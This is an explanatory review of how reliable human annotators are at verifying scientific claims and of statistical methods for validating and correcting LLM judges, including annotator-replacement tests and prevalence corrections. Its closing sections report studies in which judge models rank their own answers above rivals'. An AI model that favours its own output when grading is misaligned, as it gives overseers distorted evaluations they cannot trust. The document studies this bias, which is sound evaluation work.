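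### Why the doctors disagreed

The most common of the three causes Joseph and colleagues give is that the evidence didn't exist. Some claims don't involve a treatment. For others, a trial would be unethical, impractical or of too little medical use for anyone to run. The claims in the last round included a suspicion that a cystic fibrosis drug was causing dandruff, and another that stimulants make people sensitive to salt.

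The study's design made this problem worse. Experts saw only trial abstracts and couldn't search for themselves, although case reports or cohort studies might be more informative about an unusual side effect. When Joseph and colleagues tested their search on five claims, the abstracts it found had an average relevance of 1.7 at best, where 1 meant irrelevant and 2 somewhat relevant. Many of the "No Relevant Abstracts" verdicts may therefore be due as much to the search as to gaps in medical knowledge. In giving these verdicts, the experts also agreed, correctly as far as anyone can tell, that the abstracts couldn't settle the claim.

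A second cause was that the claims were vague or rested on a doubtful premise. One person with ADHD felt that their medication stopped working in the last ten days of each menstrual cycle. Their doctor had suggested contraceptive pills, but they were wary of the side effects and wrote that some herbs "are proven to be helping with regulating the cycle". An expert checking this has to make several decisions before reading any evidence:

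1. "Regulating" could mean easing the symptoms of menstruation or skipping it altogether, and the experts read it both ways.
2. The patients could be people with ADHD or anyone who menstruates. Feedback from the experts called ADHD a red herring. If it matters, there is probably no trial to find, and if it doesn't, ordinary trials of herbal remedies may count.
3. The experts thought that the cycle does not affect the medication, but they disagreed about whether this mistaken premise should count against the claim about herbs.

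An expert could reasonably call the claim supported, refuted or impossible to check, depending on these decisions. Joseph and colleagues cite no study showing that the poster's premise is wrong, so the experts' confident judgment on that point would also need checking. A plain "supported" could also mislead the poster, who mainly wanted their ADHD medication to work.

The third cause was that experts used the labels differently even when they understood a claim the same way. Another poster had read that pineapple juice helps with sinus problems by reducing inflammation. If this means relief within days, it is false. One expert might call it a small inaccuracy, because the juice may help a little over time, while another might call it a dangerous falsehood, because someone might drink juice instead of taking an effective treatment. The experts often accepted each other's explanations but still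 disagreed about the label. The kappas therefore understate how close their medical opinions were, but an automated checker still has to match a single label.

### When the annotator has the paper

Experts agree much more often when they have a precise claim and the part of the paper that settles it. For *SCIVER* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025), 18 computer science graduate students wrote claims about the text, charts and tables in recent papers, then edited true claims to make false ones. Each student had at least two peer-reviewed papers in their subfield. A second expert in the same field marked the evidence for each of the 3,000 claims and gave a verdict, which matched the first annotator's 94.0% of the time. Because half the claims were false, chance agreement would be about 50%, which gives a kappa of roughly 0.88.

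Wang and colleagues had two experts judge a sample of 40 claims, and they averaged 93.8% accuracy. The best model in the study, o4-mini from April 2025, scored 77.7% on the full test set. Newer models have probably closed much of that gap.

These were close to ideal conditions. The material for each claim averaged fewer than 600 words of text and one or two charts or tables. The annotators wrote each claim to have a definite answer, and a reviewer checked every claim for clarity and relevance and found that 232 needed revision. There was no label for insufficient evidence. Annotators would probably do worse if they had to find the right paper or decide whether a vague claim could be checked at all.

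### Mistakes in expert-written answers

In *SCIVER*, a second expert checked every claim, but many collections are checked less thoroughly. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) is a set of 2,500 very difficult questions that specialists around the world wrote to test AI models. FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, examined the chemistry and biology questions using human experts and AI. It concluded that about 29% had answers that were wrong or misleading according to published research. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, the specialists who reviewed the questions had spent only a few minutes on each and did not have to check its accuracy in full. The exam's makers estimated an error rate of 18% in their own check.

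Even the lower estimate is too high for an answer key. The two audits differ by 11 points, so experts can also disagree about how many errors there are. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), who have produced a verified version called HLE-Verified, list several kinds of fault, including ambiguous questions, incorrect answers and explanations that don't match the answer. A test designed to be hard for AI is especially likely to end up with such questions, because a model that answers one correctly appears to have failed.

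Experts make mistakes even in mathematics, where a proof can settle who is right. FrontierMath is a collection of research-level problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) reports that a June 2026 update addressed errors in 42% of the problems. The site systems-analysis.ru lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, out of an original 350. Some corrections concerned a problem's wording or grading, so fewer than 42% of the answers may have been wrong. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days, so mistakes are easy to make and a reviewer won't redo the work to find them.

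These are exam questions, not claims that annotators compared with evidence. For SciFact, there is a more direct test. Huang and colleagues ran their checker on 188 of its claims, leaving out those marked as lacking enough information, and it disagreed with the reference label on 29. They then had experts examine the disagreements:

- In 12 cases, the abstract did not back the label that SciFact's annotators had given.
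- For the other 17, experts compared the explanation from SciFact with the checker's, without knowing which was which. They couldn't decide in seven cases, preferred SciFact's in six and preferred the checker's in four.

One of the 12 is the claim that the gene CHEK2 is not associated with breast cancer, which SciFact labels as supported. The abstract found no convincing link for common variants of the gene, but it estimated that carriers of one rare mutation had 2.26 times the odds of breast cancer, with a margin of error that only just included no effect. The annotators applied the finding about common variants to the whole gene. Anyone reading quickly could make this mistake, and a second annotator might well repeat it.

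This audit raised the checker's estimated accuracy from 84.6% to 94.7%, but only under generous assumptions. Huang and colleagues counted all 12 mismatches with faulty labels in the checker's favour, although a faulty label doesn't prove the checker was right. They also assumed that experts would have preferred the checker as often in the seven undecided cases as in the ten decided ones, which would give it about seven of the 17. If we add only the four cases where experts did prefer the checker, its accuracy is 86.7%. Nobody re-examined the 159 claims on which the checker and SciFact agreed, so any mistakes they shared still count as correct.

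Some of the disagreements also arose without careless labelling. SciFact labels a claim about the heart risks of ADHD drugs as supported, based on an abstract that found no increase in serious cardiovascular events. The checker rejected the claim because later research, with longer follow-up, found a modest rise in cardiovascular disease more broadly. Both verdicts could be right, because SciFact's annotators judged the claim against one abstract and the checker judged it against the literature. The 12 mismatches, 6% of the claims tested, are better evidence of human error.

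### People against models

Few studies give people and models the same scientific claims. *Humans vs. LLMs on Open Domain Scientific Claim Verification*, by Curtis, Dzhaman and colleagues, does so with 23 college students and five models. It uses MSVEC2, a collection of 138 claims from fact-checking websites and science news, each paired with the abstract of a research paper. Participants first said from memory whether a claim was true, then read the abstract and decided whether it supported the claim, refuted it or didn't give enough information.

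On the first task, the students were 71% accurate and the models were between 81% and 90% accurate. GPT-4o did best, and even GPT-3.5, already old at the time, reached 85%. However, the claims came from published fact-checks and news stories, so the models may have seen the answers during training. The students also had no specialist knowledge of most of the subjects.

The published figures are also hard to reconcile. In the full collection, 54% of the claims are true, but the students' precision and recall imply that about 38% of the claims they judged were true, and GPT-4's imply less than 30%. The people and the models may not have judged the same mix of claims. The models probably do better than people on this task, but the size of their lead is uncertain.

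Judging abstracts is closer to an annotator's job, and the results were mixed. With a simple instruction, GPT-4 had a higher F1 than the students for all three labels, while GPT-3.5 had a lower one. Adding a worked example to the prompt raised GPT-4o's F1 for refuted claims from 0.55 to 0.74, compared with 0.53 for the students. Refuted claims were difficult for the students and the models alike, which is a problem if the goal is to catch false claims. Current models are far stronger than these five, so they would probably beat untrained students by more, but that wouldn't show that they could replace specialists.

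A comparison like this makes sense only if the people did the work themselves. Curtis and colleagues told the students not to consult outside sources, but the students answered on their own devices and in their own time, over as many as ten days, so they could have used a chatbot. Their scores suggest that few did, because widespread copying from models that were at least 81% accurate would have raised the students' average well above 71%. This evidence is indirect, and similar evidence will be harder to get as chatbots' answers become harder to tell from an expert's.

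Hidden test claims catch careless annotators, but an annotator who copies from a good chatbot will pass, and making full pay depend on passing gives people a reason to copy. To catch copying, the tests would have to include claims that current chatbots get wrong, and researchers would have to keep replacing them.

Researchers sometimes let human annotators use language models. Huang and colleagues had experts re-check 30 disputed claims from ExpertQA, a collection of AI answers to specialists' questions, and allowed them to use search engines and language models. The experts agreed with Huang and colleagues' checker on 28 of the 30. ExpertQA's labels may well be wrong that often on the disputed claims, but an expert who asks a model for help may also pick up the same mistake the checker made. The 28 verdicts therefore support the checker less strongly than they would if the experts had worked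 without a model.

### Where human verdicts hold up

Expertise alone doesn't explain why annotators did well in some of these studies and badly in others. Huang and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both used graduate students with publications in the relevant field, and both created false claims by editing true ones. Accuracy was 60.8% in Huang and colleagues' study and 93.8% in Wang and colleagues'. The tests had different shares of false claims, and the second figure comes from only 40 claims, but the 33-point gap probably arose mainly because Wang and colleagues' experts had the evidence on the screen, while Huang and colleagues' students had to find it.

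The amount of reasoning a claim requires also matters, though less. Wang and colleagues' experts were right every time when one piece of information settled a claim, and 90% of the time when it required several steps or specialist knowledge of methods. The errors in FrontierMath suggest that accuracy falls further when the reasoning takes hours instead of minutes, even for questions with a definite answer.

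Narrow expertise and fatigue become serious problems when annotators have to search to check a claim. In a pilot by Huang and colleagues, a specialist in training language models worked more slowly and made more mistakes when checking a report about how such models search for information, which outsiders would consider the same field. Annotators also concentrated well on the first few claims but got worse as the session went on.

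The usual remedy is to add more annotators, which works when each can judge the evidence independently. In the pilot, second annotators from a neighbouring specialty often deferred to the first, which raised agreement without making the verdicts more accurate. A high kappa is therefore much stronger evidence of accuracy when annotators check a claim against a short excerpt than when they judge a claim about a whole literature that only one of them knows well. For vague claims like the one about herbs, more annotators will mostly produce more interpretations, so someone has to settle what the claim means before a verdict from a person or a model is very useful.

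## Testing a model judge against human labels, and correcting its results

A team that has human verdicts on 100 claims and needs to check 10,000 more can use a model in two ways. It can have the model label the remaining claims if a test shows that the model labels about as well as a person. Or it can use a small sample of human verdicts to correct the model's totals. In both cases the human verdicts are the standard, although specialists working alone miss many errors.

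### Comparing the model with one annotator at a time

Researchers usually report how often a model matches the annotators' majority verdict. No agreed score justifies replacing anyone, and individual annotators don't always match the majority either. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, compare the model with each annotator in turn. They recommend at least three annotators and 50 to 100 items. For claims, the test works like this:

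1. Leave out one annotator. For each claim, calculate the share of the remaining annotators who agree with the model, and the share who agree with the person left out.
2. Set d = 1 if the person has the higher share, d = −1 if the model has, and d = 0 if they tie.
3. Average d over all n claims. The result equals H − M, where H is the share of claims on which the person does at least as well as the model, and M is the share on which the model does at least as well as the person.
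4. Test whether this average is clearly below a margin, ε, which allows for the model's lower cost.
5. Repeat for every annotator. The model passes if it succeeds against at least half of them.

The fourth step is a one-sided t-test, where s is the standard deviation of d:

t = (average d − ε) / (s / √n)

A more negative t is stronger evidence that the model falls short of the person by less than the margin, if at all. Calderon and colleagues suggest a margin of 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators such as trained students, and 0.1 for crowd workers. Experts get the largest margin because replacing them saves the most money and effort.

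In an invented example, three experts label 100 claims "supported" or "not supported". They all agree on 75 claims, and the model disagrees with them on 15 of those. They split two to one on the other 25, and the model agrees with the majority on 18.

| Expert left out | Model closer to the other two | Expert closer | Tie | Average d | t | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 15 | 75 | 0.05 | −3.00 | 0.002 |
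| Ben | 6 | 15 | 79 | 0.09 | −2.44 | 0.008 |
| Cara | 2 | 15 | 83 | 0.13 | −1.78 | 0.039 |

For Ana, s is 0.5, so t = (0.05 − 0.20) / (0.5 / 10) = −3. All three p-values are below the usual 0.05 threshold, but running several tests makes it more likely that at least one falls below it by chance. Calderon and colleagues therefore use a stricter rule, the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure. With three tests, it compares the smallest p-value with 0.009, the next with 0.018 and the largest with 0.027. The model succeeds against Ana and Ben but not Cara, and two out of three is enough to pass.

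This model contradicted the three experts on a fifth of the claims on which they all agreed, which many editors would find hard to accept. It passed because of the size of the margin, and with ε = 0.15 it would not have succeeded against any of the experts.

The example also shows that, with three annotators and two labels, the person left out can be closer to the others than the model is only when all three humans agree and the model doesn't. Claims that split the humans can therefore help the model's score but never hurt it, even when the model gives the same label as the lone dissenter.

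### How much the margin allows

A margin of 0.2 is generous for scientific claims with a clear answer. In *SCIVER*, two experts averaged 93.8% and the best model scored 77.7%. If the remaining annotators are nearly always right, average d roughly equals the gap in accuracy, which is about 0.16 here. That is within the margin, so the model would probably pass if tested on several hundred claims, despite making more than three times as many mistakes as the experts.

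When Calderon and colleagues varied the margin for four models on ten datasets, almost every model passed at margins above 0.3 and almost every model failed below 0.05. They accept any margin that a researcher can reasonably justify, including by the consequences of a mistake. In medicine, the potential harm should weigh heavily in favor of a smaller margin, even though the annotators are expensive. A team should also choose the margin before seeing the results, since it can easily determine whether a model passes.

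A model can also pass by outperforming people who label carelessly, so Calderon and colleagues tell researchers to report how well the annotators agree, and to use a small margin and more items when agreement is low. If only one expert is available, they suggest recruiting less qualified people and testing whether the model matches the expert better than those recruits do.

Even with excellent annotators, the test measures how closely the model agrees with them as a group. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for categories such as "supported" and "not supported", the judge that scores highest is one that always repeats the annotators' majority verdict. If the annotators all overlook a swapped citation and the model catches it, the model's score goes down.

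### When different people label different claims

The Alternative Annotator Test compares each person with the model, so it needs enough labels from each person, at least 30 for the t-test. That is difficult when an expert needs hours to judge one claim. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) drops this requirement. It needs at least three human labels for each item but doesn't use information about who gave them.

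A computer draws a random sample of the items, with repeats allowed, and picks three human labels for each. It makes a second copy of the table in which the model's label replaces one of the three. It then calculates agreement in both tables with Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that can handle several annotators and missing labels. With R_h for agreement among the humans and R_m for agreement in the mixed table, each round produces:

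adjusted gap = R_m − R_h + 0.1 × (1 − R_h)

The last term is the margin, which allows disagreement to grow by a tenth. Agreement in the mixed table can fall to 0.56 if the humans agree at 0.60, but only to 0.89 if they agree at 0.90. Omar and colleagues repeat the draw 300 times, and the model passes if the adjusted gap is above zero in about 95% of the draws. They shrink the margin for panels larger than three, because replacing one label then has less effect.

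For scientific claims, a margin that shrinks as human agreement rises is more suitable than a fixed margin of 0.2. SciFact's annotators had a kappa of 0.75, which would give a margin of only 0.025. But the margin is widest when annotators barely agree and their labels are least reliable. In simulations, a model that answered at random began to pass once human agreement fell below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues advise against using the test when agreement is below 0.2. That would exclude the overall verdicts in the last round of Joseph and colleagues' study of Reddit health claims, where kappa was 0.124.

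The simulations also suggest that the newer test leads to better decisions than the older one. With 200 items, the newer test accepted 98% of models that were more accurate than the simulated annotators and fewer than 5% of those that were less accurate. With 100 items, it accepted 88% of the more accurate models. Three of the paper's six authors designed the older test, so they had little reason to understate its performance.

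Labeling even 100 items can take a lot of expert time. The doctors in Joseph and colleagues' study needed 20 minutes per claim, and at that rate three verdicts on each of 100 claims would take 100 hours.

Omar and colleagues acknowledge that the test can't detect errors that the model shares with the annotators. When they simulated a bias common to both, models noisier than the humans still passed less than 5% of the time, so a shared bias doesn't necessarily let a bad model pass. But the test compares the model only with the annotators. If the model and the annotators all apply a finding about some variants of a gene to the whole gene, they agree perfectly and the model passes with the wrong verdict.

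### Results on real data

Calderon and colleagues tested six models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. On eight of their ten datasets, at least one model passed without examples in the prompt, and on a ninth, some passed when given four. Omar and colleagues tested 18 newer models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset when they reasoned step by step, and in 95 when each used its best prompt. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of the 20 datasets. Results depended more on the task than on the model. Every model passed on restaurant reviews, and none passed on persuasiveness.

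Neither team included a collection of scientific claims, so the evidence closest to an annotator's job in science comes from three other tasks.

In one medical test, Calderon and colleagues compared four models with six skilled annotators who had scored features of skin lesions that help doctors recognise melanoma. Gemini 1.5 Pro succeeded against all six people and GPT-4o against none. When they split the task by feature, all the models passed on colour but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders. An overall pass for "lesion scoring" would have hidden this difference. An overall pass for "claim checking" could likewise hide differences if the test mixes statistics copied from an abstract with claims about cause and effect.

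Another task, rating whether a summary is consistent with its source article, resembles judging whether a source supports a claim. Expert annotators gave the top score 89% of the time. Mistral-7B, a small open model, also gave most summaries the top score and passed the test, even though its scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with the experts' across the whole dataset. Better models failed because they gave the top score only about 30% of the time. This is another example of the problem with lopsided batches. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving rare labels more weight, and any test on mostly true claims should probably do so.

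In ChaosNLI, one of Omar and colleagues' datasets, annotators judged whether one sentence follows from another, and their agreement was only 0.28. When a model's label replaced one of the three human labels, agreement stayed the same or rose for eight of the eleven models. This is encouraging for short passages, but the task didn't include finding the right paper or reading a table.

The best evidence that a pass indicates accuracy comes from photographs that Omar and colleagues had independent labels for. Of 45 combinations of model and prompt, nine were at least as accurate as the average human. Eight of those nine passed, and none of the other 36 did. However, the humans labeled 94% of the photographs correctly. Huang and colleagues' specialists did far worse on the hidden test claims, and no comparable study shows whether a pass would still indicate accuracy with annotators like that.

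### Claims with more than one defensible verdict

Both tests treat disagreement among annotators mainly as noise, but some claims are loose enough that two verdicts are reasonable. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) show in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* that forcing people to choose one verdict on such claims can make the wrong model look best.

Suppose 100 experts judge the claim that pineapple juice helps with sinus problems. Thirty would accept only "supported", 20 would accept only "not supported", and 50 think either is defensible, depending on what "helps" means. If 40 of those 50 choose "supported" when they have to pick, the verdict is 70 to 30 in favour. If only ten do, it is 60 to 40 against, so the reference label changes even though the experts' views of the claim are the same. A model that also rates both verdicts as defensible, but tends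 to pick the less popular one, is marked wrong.

Researchers can fix this by letting annotators select every verdict they find reasonable. In this example, 80% accept "supported" and 70% accept "not supported", whichever they would have chosen if limited to one. Researchers can collect the same information from the model and compare the percentages. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, proves that these percentages can't be worked out from single choices, even if nobody makes a mistake, unless the options include "both are reasonable". Adding that option also saves work, because in that version's simulations, one rating per item with a complete set of options was as useful for choosing a judge as three ratings per item without one.

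Across 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, Guerdan and colleagues found that judges chosen by the usual validation methods performed up to 31% worse than those chosen by their own method. The earlier version of the paper reports less one-sided results. Its case study used comments that people had rated for toxicity, and the researchers had to assume how many raters who chose "not toxic" or "hard to say" would also have accepted "toxic". When they assumed none would, the best judge was the one chosen by comparison with the majority vote. It made the same decision as the humans on 61% of comments, compared with 6% for the judge chosen by a method based on acceptable sets. When they assumed 40% would, the figures were 42% and 96% respectively. Because the results depend so heavily on this assumption, it is better to ask raters which verdicts they would accept than to guess.

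These findings apply only partly to science, because whether a drug shortens an illness doesn't depend on who is judging, unlike whether a comment is toxic. Annotators can still interpret a claim differently, or draw the line between "supported" and "partly supported" in different places. A label of "inconclusive" also doesn't mean that two answers are both reasonable. An annotator who chooses it after finding no relevant trial is giving a definite verdict on the evidence, and a model that answers "supported" is wrong.

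### Correcting the share of true statements

A model that isn't good enough to replace annotators can still help estimate an overall figure, such as the share of statements in a set of reports that are true. The simplest correction to its estimate uses the model's sensitivity, which is the share of true statements it passes, and its specificity, which is the share of false statements it rejects.

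Let p be the true share of true statements. The judge passes some of these correctly and also passes some false ones by mistake, so its pass rate, q, is

q = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for p gives

p = (q + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Take a judge that passes 80% of statements, recognises 95% of the true ones and catches 60% of the false ones:

p = (0.80 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.60 − 1) = 0.40 / 0.55 = 0.727

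So about 73% of the statements are true. In a batch of 1,000, the judge passes 691 of the 727 true statements and 109 of the 273 false ones, which adds up to the 800 that passed. The correction fixes the total but doesn't show which individual verdicts are wrong, and about one in seven of the statements that passed is false.

The formula, called the Rogan–Gladen correction, requires knowing the judge's sensitivity and specificity. If specificity were 0.50 instead of 0.60, the corrected share would be 67%, and if it were 0.70, it would be 77%. A team that checks 100 random statements by hand will find only about 27 false ones, too few to estimate specificity even to within ten points. If sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, the judge passes true and false statements equally often and the formula divides by zero. If they add up to only slightly more than 1, small errors in either rate can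 produce a corrected share below 0% or above 100%.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, which statisticians introduced in 2023, measures how far the judge's average is from the human average in a random sample, then adjusts the judge's average for the whole batch by that difference. It doesn't require estimating the two rates.

Suppose a team has 10,000 statements:

1. The judge labels all of them and passes 80%.
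2. The team draws 200 at random, and people check them.
3. In this sample, the judge passed 22 statements that people marked false and rejected seven that people marked true.
4. The average difference between the human and the model verdicts is therefore (7 − 22) / 200 = −0.075.
5. Adding this to the judge's average gives 0.80 − 0.075 = 72.5%.

The human verdicts alone would also have produced an estimate. If the judge passed 156 of the 200 sampled statements, people marked 156 − 22 + 7 = 141 as true, which is 70.5%. But the judge passed only 78% of the sample, compared with 80% of the full batch, which suggests that the sample contained a slightly higher share of false statements. Prediction-powered inference uses the judge's other 9,800 verdicts to adjust for this difference.

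The table below compares the methods for a judge with the error rates above. The last column is the typical 95% margin of error with 200 human verdicts.

| Method | Estimate | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Human verdicts alone | 70.5% | ±6.2 points |
| Sensitivity and specificity, estimated from the 200 | 74.0% | ±8.1 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 72.5% | ±5.2 points |

The sensitivity and specificity correction is less precise here than using the human labels alone, because it relies on error rates that 200 verdicts can't measure well. It makes more sense when a large and relevant study has already measured those rates. Prediction-powered inference is modestly more precise than the human sample alone. A later version, PPI++, gives the judge less weight when it is less informative, which would reduce the margin of error to about 4.9 points. Even unlimited verdicts from a judge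 like this one would improve precision no more than about 120 extra human labels would.

### Limiting the judge's possible error rates

In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) try to get more from a small sample by ruling out implausible error rates. They jointly estimate θ, the share of outputs that are failures (here, false statements); TPR, the share of failures that the judge catches; and FPR, the share of good outputs that it wrongly rejects. In the terms used above, TPR is specificity and FPR is 1 − sensitivity, because they count a failure as the positive result.

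Constrained maximum likelihood estimates three numbers: θ, the share of statements that are false; TPR, the probability that the judge rejects a false statement; and FPR, the probability that it rejects a true one. It uses every statement, whether or not a human has labelled it. The probability that a statement is false and the judge rejects it is θ × TPR, and the probability that it is true and the judge rejects it is (1 − θ) × FPR. When only the judge has labelled a statement, the probability of a rejection is the sum of the two. The method finds the values of θ, TPR and FPR that make all the observed verdicts most probable, while keeping TPR and FPR within set limits.

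The limits on TPR and FPR come from the human sample. In the example, people marked 59 statements false, and the judge rejected 37 of them. Shen and colleagues would use these counts to calculate a range with a 75% probability of containing TPR, about 0.55 to 0.69. The judge also rejected seven of the 141 statements that people marked true, so the limits for FPR would be about 0.03 and 0.08. More human labels narrow both ranges.

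The tests used toxic comments and unsafe chatbot answers, not scientific claims. The method reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with the alternatives, including PPI++. A version that groups items by the judge's confidence and estimates error rates separately for each group reduced it by up to about 30%. Because these figures are for squared error, the typical error shrinks by less. At the maximum reductions, a typical error of 5.0 percentage points would fall to about 4.8 with the basic method and 4.2 with the grouped one. The gains were largest when human labels were scarce.

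This approach may introduce bias. Shen and colleagues analysed a simplified case in which the researcher fixes TPR and FPR at slightly wrong values, and the resulting error in θ remained however much data they added. When few statements are false, a mistake about FPR matters more than an equal mistake about TPR, because the judge has far more true statements to reject wrongly. If 5% of statements are false, it matters 19 times as much. The ranges they recommend in practice should be safer than fixed values, but their mathematical results don't cover ranges.

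The method also handles only two labels. A checker that separates contradicted claims from inconclusive ones has more than two error rates, because it can confuse each of its three labels with either of the others. Shen and colleagues leave support for more labels to future work, so for now a team would have to merge its labels into two.

### When the human sample is wrong

All three corrections treat the human verdicts as correct. Suppose the annotators recognise every true statement but catch only 60% of the false ones, a rate within the possible range for Huang and colleagues' specialists on planted errors. If 73% of the statements are true, the annotators would mark 73% + 0.4 × 27% ≈ 84% as true. With enough data, every method here converges to 84%, because each estimates what the annotators would have said about the whole batch. The judge's uncorrected figure was 80%, so correcting it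 moves the estimate further from the true 73%.

More labels of the same kind make this worse, because the margin of error shrinks around the wrong number. The limits in Shen and colleagues' method don't help either, because they come from the same verdicts. Guerdan and colleagues similarly object that if forcing people to choose one verdict distorts the human ratings, the estimate corrected by prediction-powered inference will be distorted too. A team with a limited budget may therefore do better to have people check 100 statements carefully, with the evidence in front of them, than 200 from memory or a quick search.

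An unrepresentative sample can bias the corrected estimate even when every human verdict is right. Suppose people check only the easy statements, where the judge catches 90% of the false ones, compared with 60% across all statements. The sensitivity and specificity correction then gives 82%, and prediction-powered inference gives 81%, but the actual share of true statements is 73%. A team could make this mistake without noticing, for example by checking only claims whose sources are free to read, or by measuring the judge on planted errors that are more obvious than natural ones.

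A team using the sensitivity and specificity correction can deliberately check equal numbers of true and false statements, even if the full batch has a different mix, as long as the checked statements are as hard for the judge as those in the full batch. Prediction-powered inference in its basic form needs a random sample from that batch. If a team wants people to check more of the doubtful statements, it has to record each statement's chance of selection and weight the results accordingly. The team also needs a new human-checked sample when it switches to another model, changes the prompt or moves to another field, since any of these can change the judge's error rates.

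## The circular problem of using models to grade models

Specialists are expensive and miss many errors, so researchers often let one model decide whether another was right. According to Shen and colleagues, most evaluation pipelines either treat a model judge's output as the truth or adjust it by rules of thumb. The objection to this is a short argument:

1. A team can rely on a judge's verdicts only if it knows how accurate the judge is.
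2. It measures that accuracy by comparing the verdicts with reference labels.
3. If a model produced the reference labels, the comparison is only as good as that model.
4. The team therefore needs to know that model's accuracy too, which takes it back to the first step.

The verdicts could still be right despite this argument. Two models that grade each other could produce the same scores whether both are excellent and almost always right or both are poor and make the same mistakes, so the team couldn't tell from the scores alone which pair it had.

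Some published studies of model judges rely on other models to check them. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a study of judges that assess code, experts scored only 15 of the 54 test items, and a model calibrated on their scores labelled the other 39. Most of the agreement the study reports is therefore between models. In some of their tests, Kumar and colleagues used a small language model to decide whether a judge's complaint pointed at a marked error. No person audited its decisions, and they advise readers to give more weight to the results that don't depend on that model.

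Models can produce very bad labels. GPT-4 wrote the reference answers for the math and reasoning questions in MT-Bench, a popular test of chatbots. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) reviewed all 40 answers and found that 15 were wrong or reached the right answer by invalid reasoning.

### Three kinds of circle

People call three different situations circular:

- **Self-grading.** A model judges its own output and may favour it.
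- **Grading a relative.** A model judges the output of another model that makes similar mistakes, so it accepts errors it would have made itself.
- **Learning the answer key.** Researchers train or tune a model on a set of labels, then score it against labels from the same source.

When a model produced the labels, a high score may only show that the model being graded has learned the labeller's habits, including its mistakes. Human labels cause the same problem. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) points out that judges trained on human ratings inherit the raters' biases. The problem is milder when researchers revise a benchmark with help from the system they score on it.

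However, a model doesn't have to copy all of its teacher's mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, trained larger models on labels from smaller ones that already specialised in the task. Before training, the larger models averaged 75.1% accuracy and the smaller ones 79.2%. Afterwards the larger models averaged 82.5%, and they gained most when the two models' mistakes differed. Scoring the trained models against their teachers' labels would have hidden some of this improvement, because each teacher mistake they corrected would have counted as an error.

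### Self-preference

A model that ranks its own answers first may be biased, or its answers may be the best. To distinguish between these explanations, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) compares how different models rank the same answer. Eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, answered 620 questions that practising US physicians had submitted to OpenEvidence. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question, shown in random order without model names. Including a set of simulated consultations and some extra tests, the study covers 13,760 judgments.

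The main measure is

rank bias = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the model's own judge

If a model ranks its own answer second and the other models rank it fourth on average, the bias is two positions. The bias averaged 1.22 positions across all the questions, and all eight judges favoured their own answers.

| Judge | Rivals' answers it ranked below its own | Rank bias |
|---|---|---|
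| Claude Opus 5 | 99.4% | +0.97 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 93.7% | +2.22 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.5% | +2.94 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 18.8% | +0.32 |

The middle column alone would be misleading. Opus almost always put its own answer first, but the other judges usually put Opus's answer first too. The small Qwen model would look unbiased because it ranked most rivals above itself, but it placed its own answers a little higher than the other judges did. The two GPT models had the largest bias, which matters because OpenAI's models are the most common judges in medical AI studies.

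The scoring instructions didn't cause the bias. When the judges ranked answers to 100 of the questions without the five-part rubric, the bias was 1.26 positions, and seven of the eight still clearly favoured their own answers. Showing the judges who had written each answer reduced the bias by about 0.09 positions, so hiding the names, the obvious precaution, achieves very little. In the simulated consultations, the bias was about half as large.

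The 1.22-position gap slightly overstates how far a judge raises its own answer. When the other seven judges move their own answers up, they push the eighth judge's answer down, which widens the gap. Correcting for this reduces the gap to about 1.07 positions.

A more serious limitation is that the study uses the other seven judges as the standard for measuring a judge's bias. If GPT-5.6 Sol is right about a point of medicine and the others are wrong, its correct ranking counts as bias. Ansari and colleagues had not finished comparing the judges with physicians, so their study shows that judges rank their own answers differently from how other judges rank them, but not how often this leads to a wrong verdict.

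The measure also doesn't explain why a judge prefers its own answer. A model that believes something false will probably write it in its answer and then approve of it when it grades. It would approve of the same falsehood from anyone else. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested for this as follows:

1. Take questions on which the judge gave a worse answer than another model.
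2. Ask the judge to choose between the two answers, and record the probability it gives its own.
3. Replace the judge's answer with a similarly bad one from a third model, and ask again.
4. Subtract the second probability from the first. The remainder is self-preference.

On a set of math problems, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 54.1% of being correct. It gave other models' wrong answers about 34%, so only about 20 points of the 54.1% came from self-preference. Llama 3.2 3B showed no self-preference, since it gave its own wrong answers 30.6% and other models' about five points more.

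Roytburg and colleagues repeated the experiments of four earlier studies with this control, using 37,448 comparisons. Only 10.4% of the self-preference those methods measured remained, and about half of the results were no longer statistically significant. The remainder varied widely between models, and the average appears to include some for which it was negative. For Qwen2.5-72B, 31% to 40% remained on tests of math, general knowledge and code, although each result is based on 50 questions or fewer. Larger models tended to keep more of their bias, and nearly all the judges tested were much older than those in the medical study, so these results don't show that self-preference in current models is mostly an illusion.

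Even this study had the same circular problem, because it used a majority vote of three other models to decide which answer was better on open-ended tasks such as translation.

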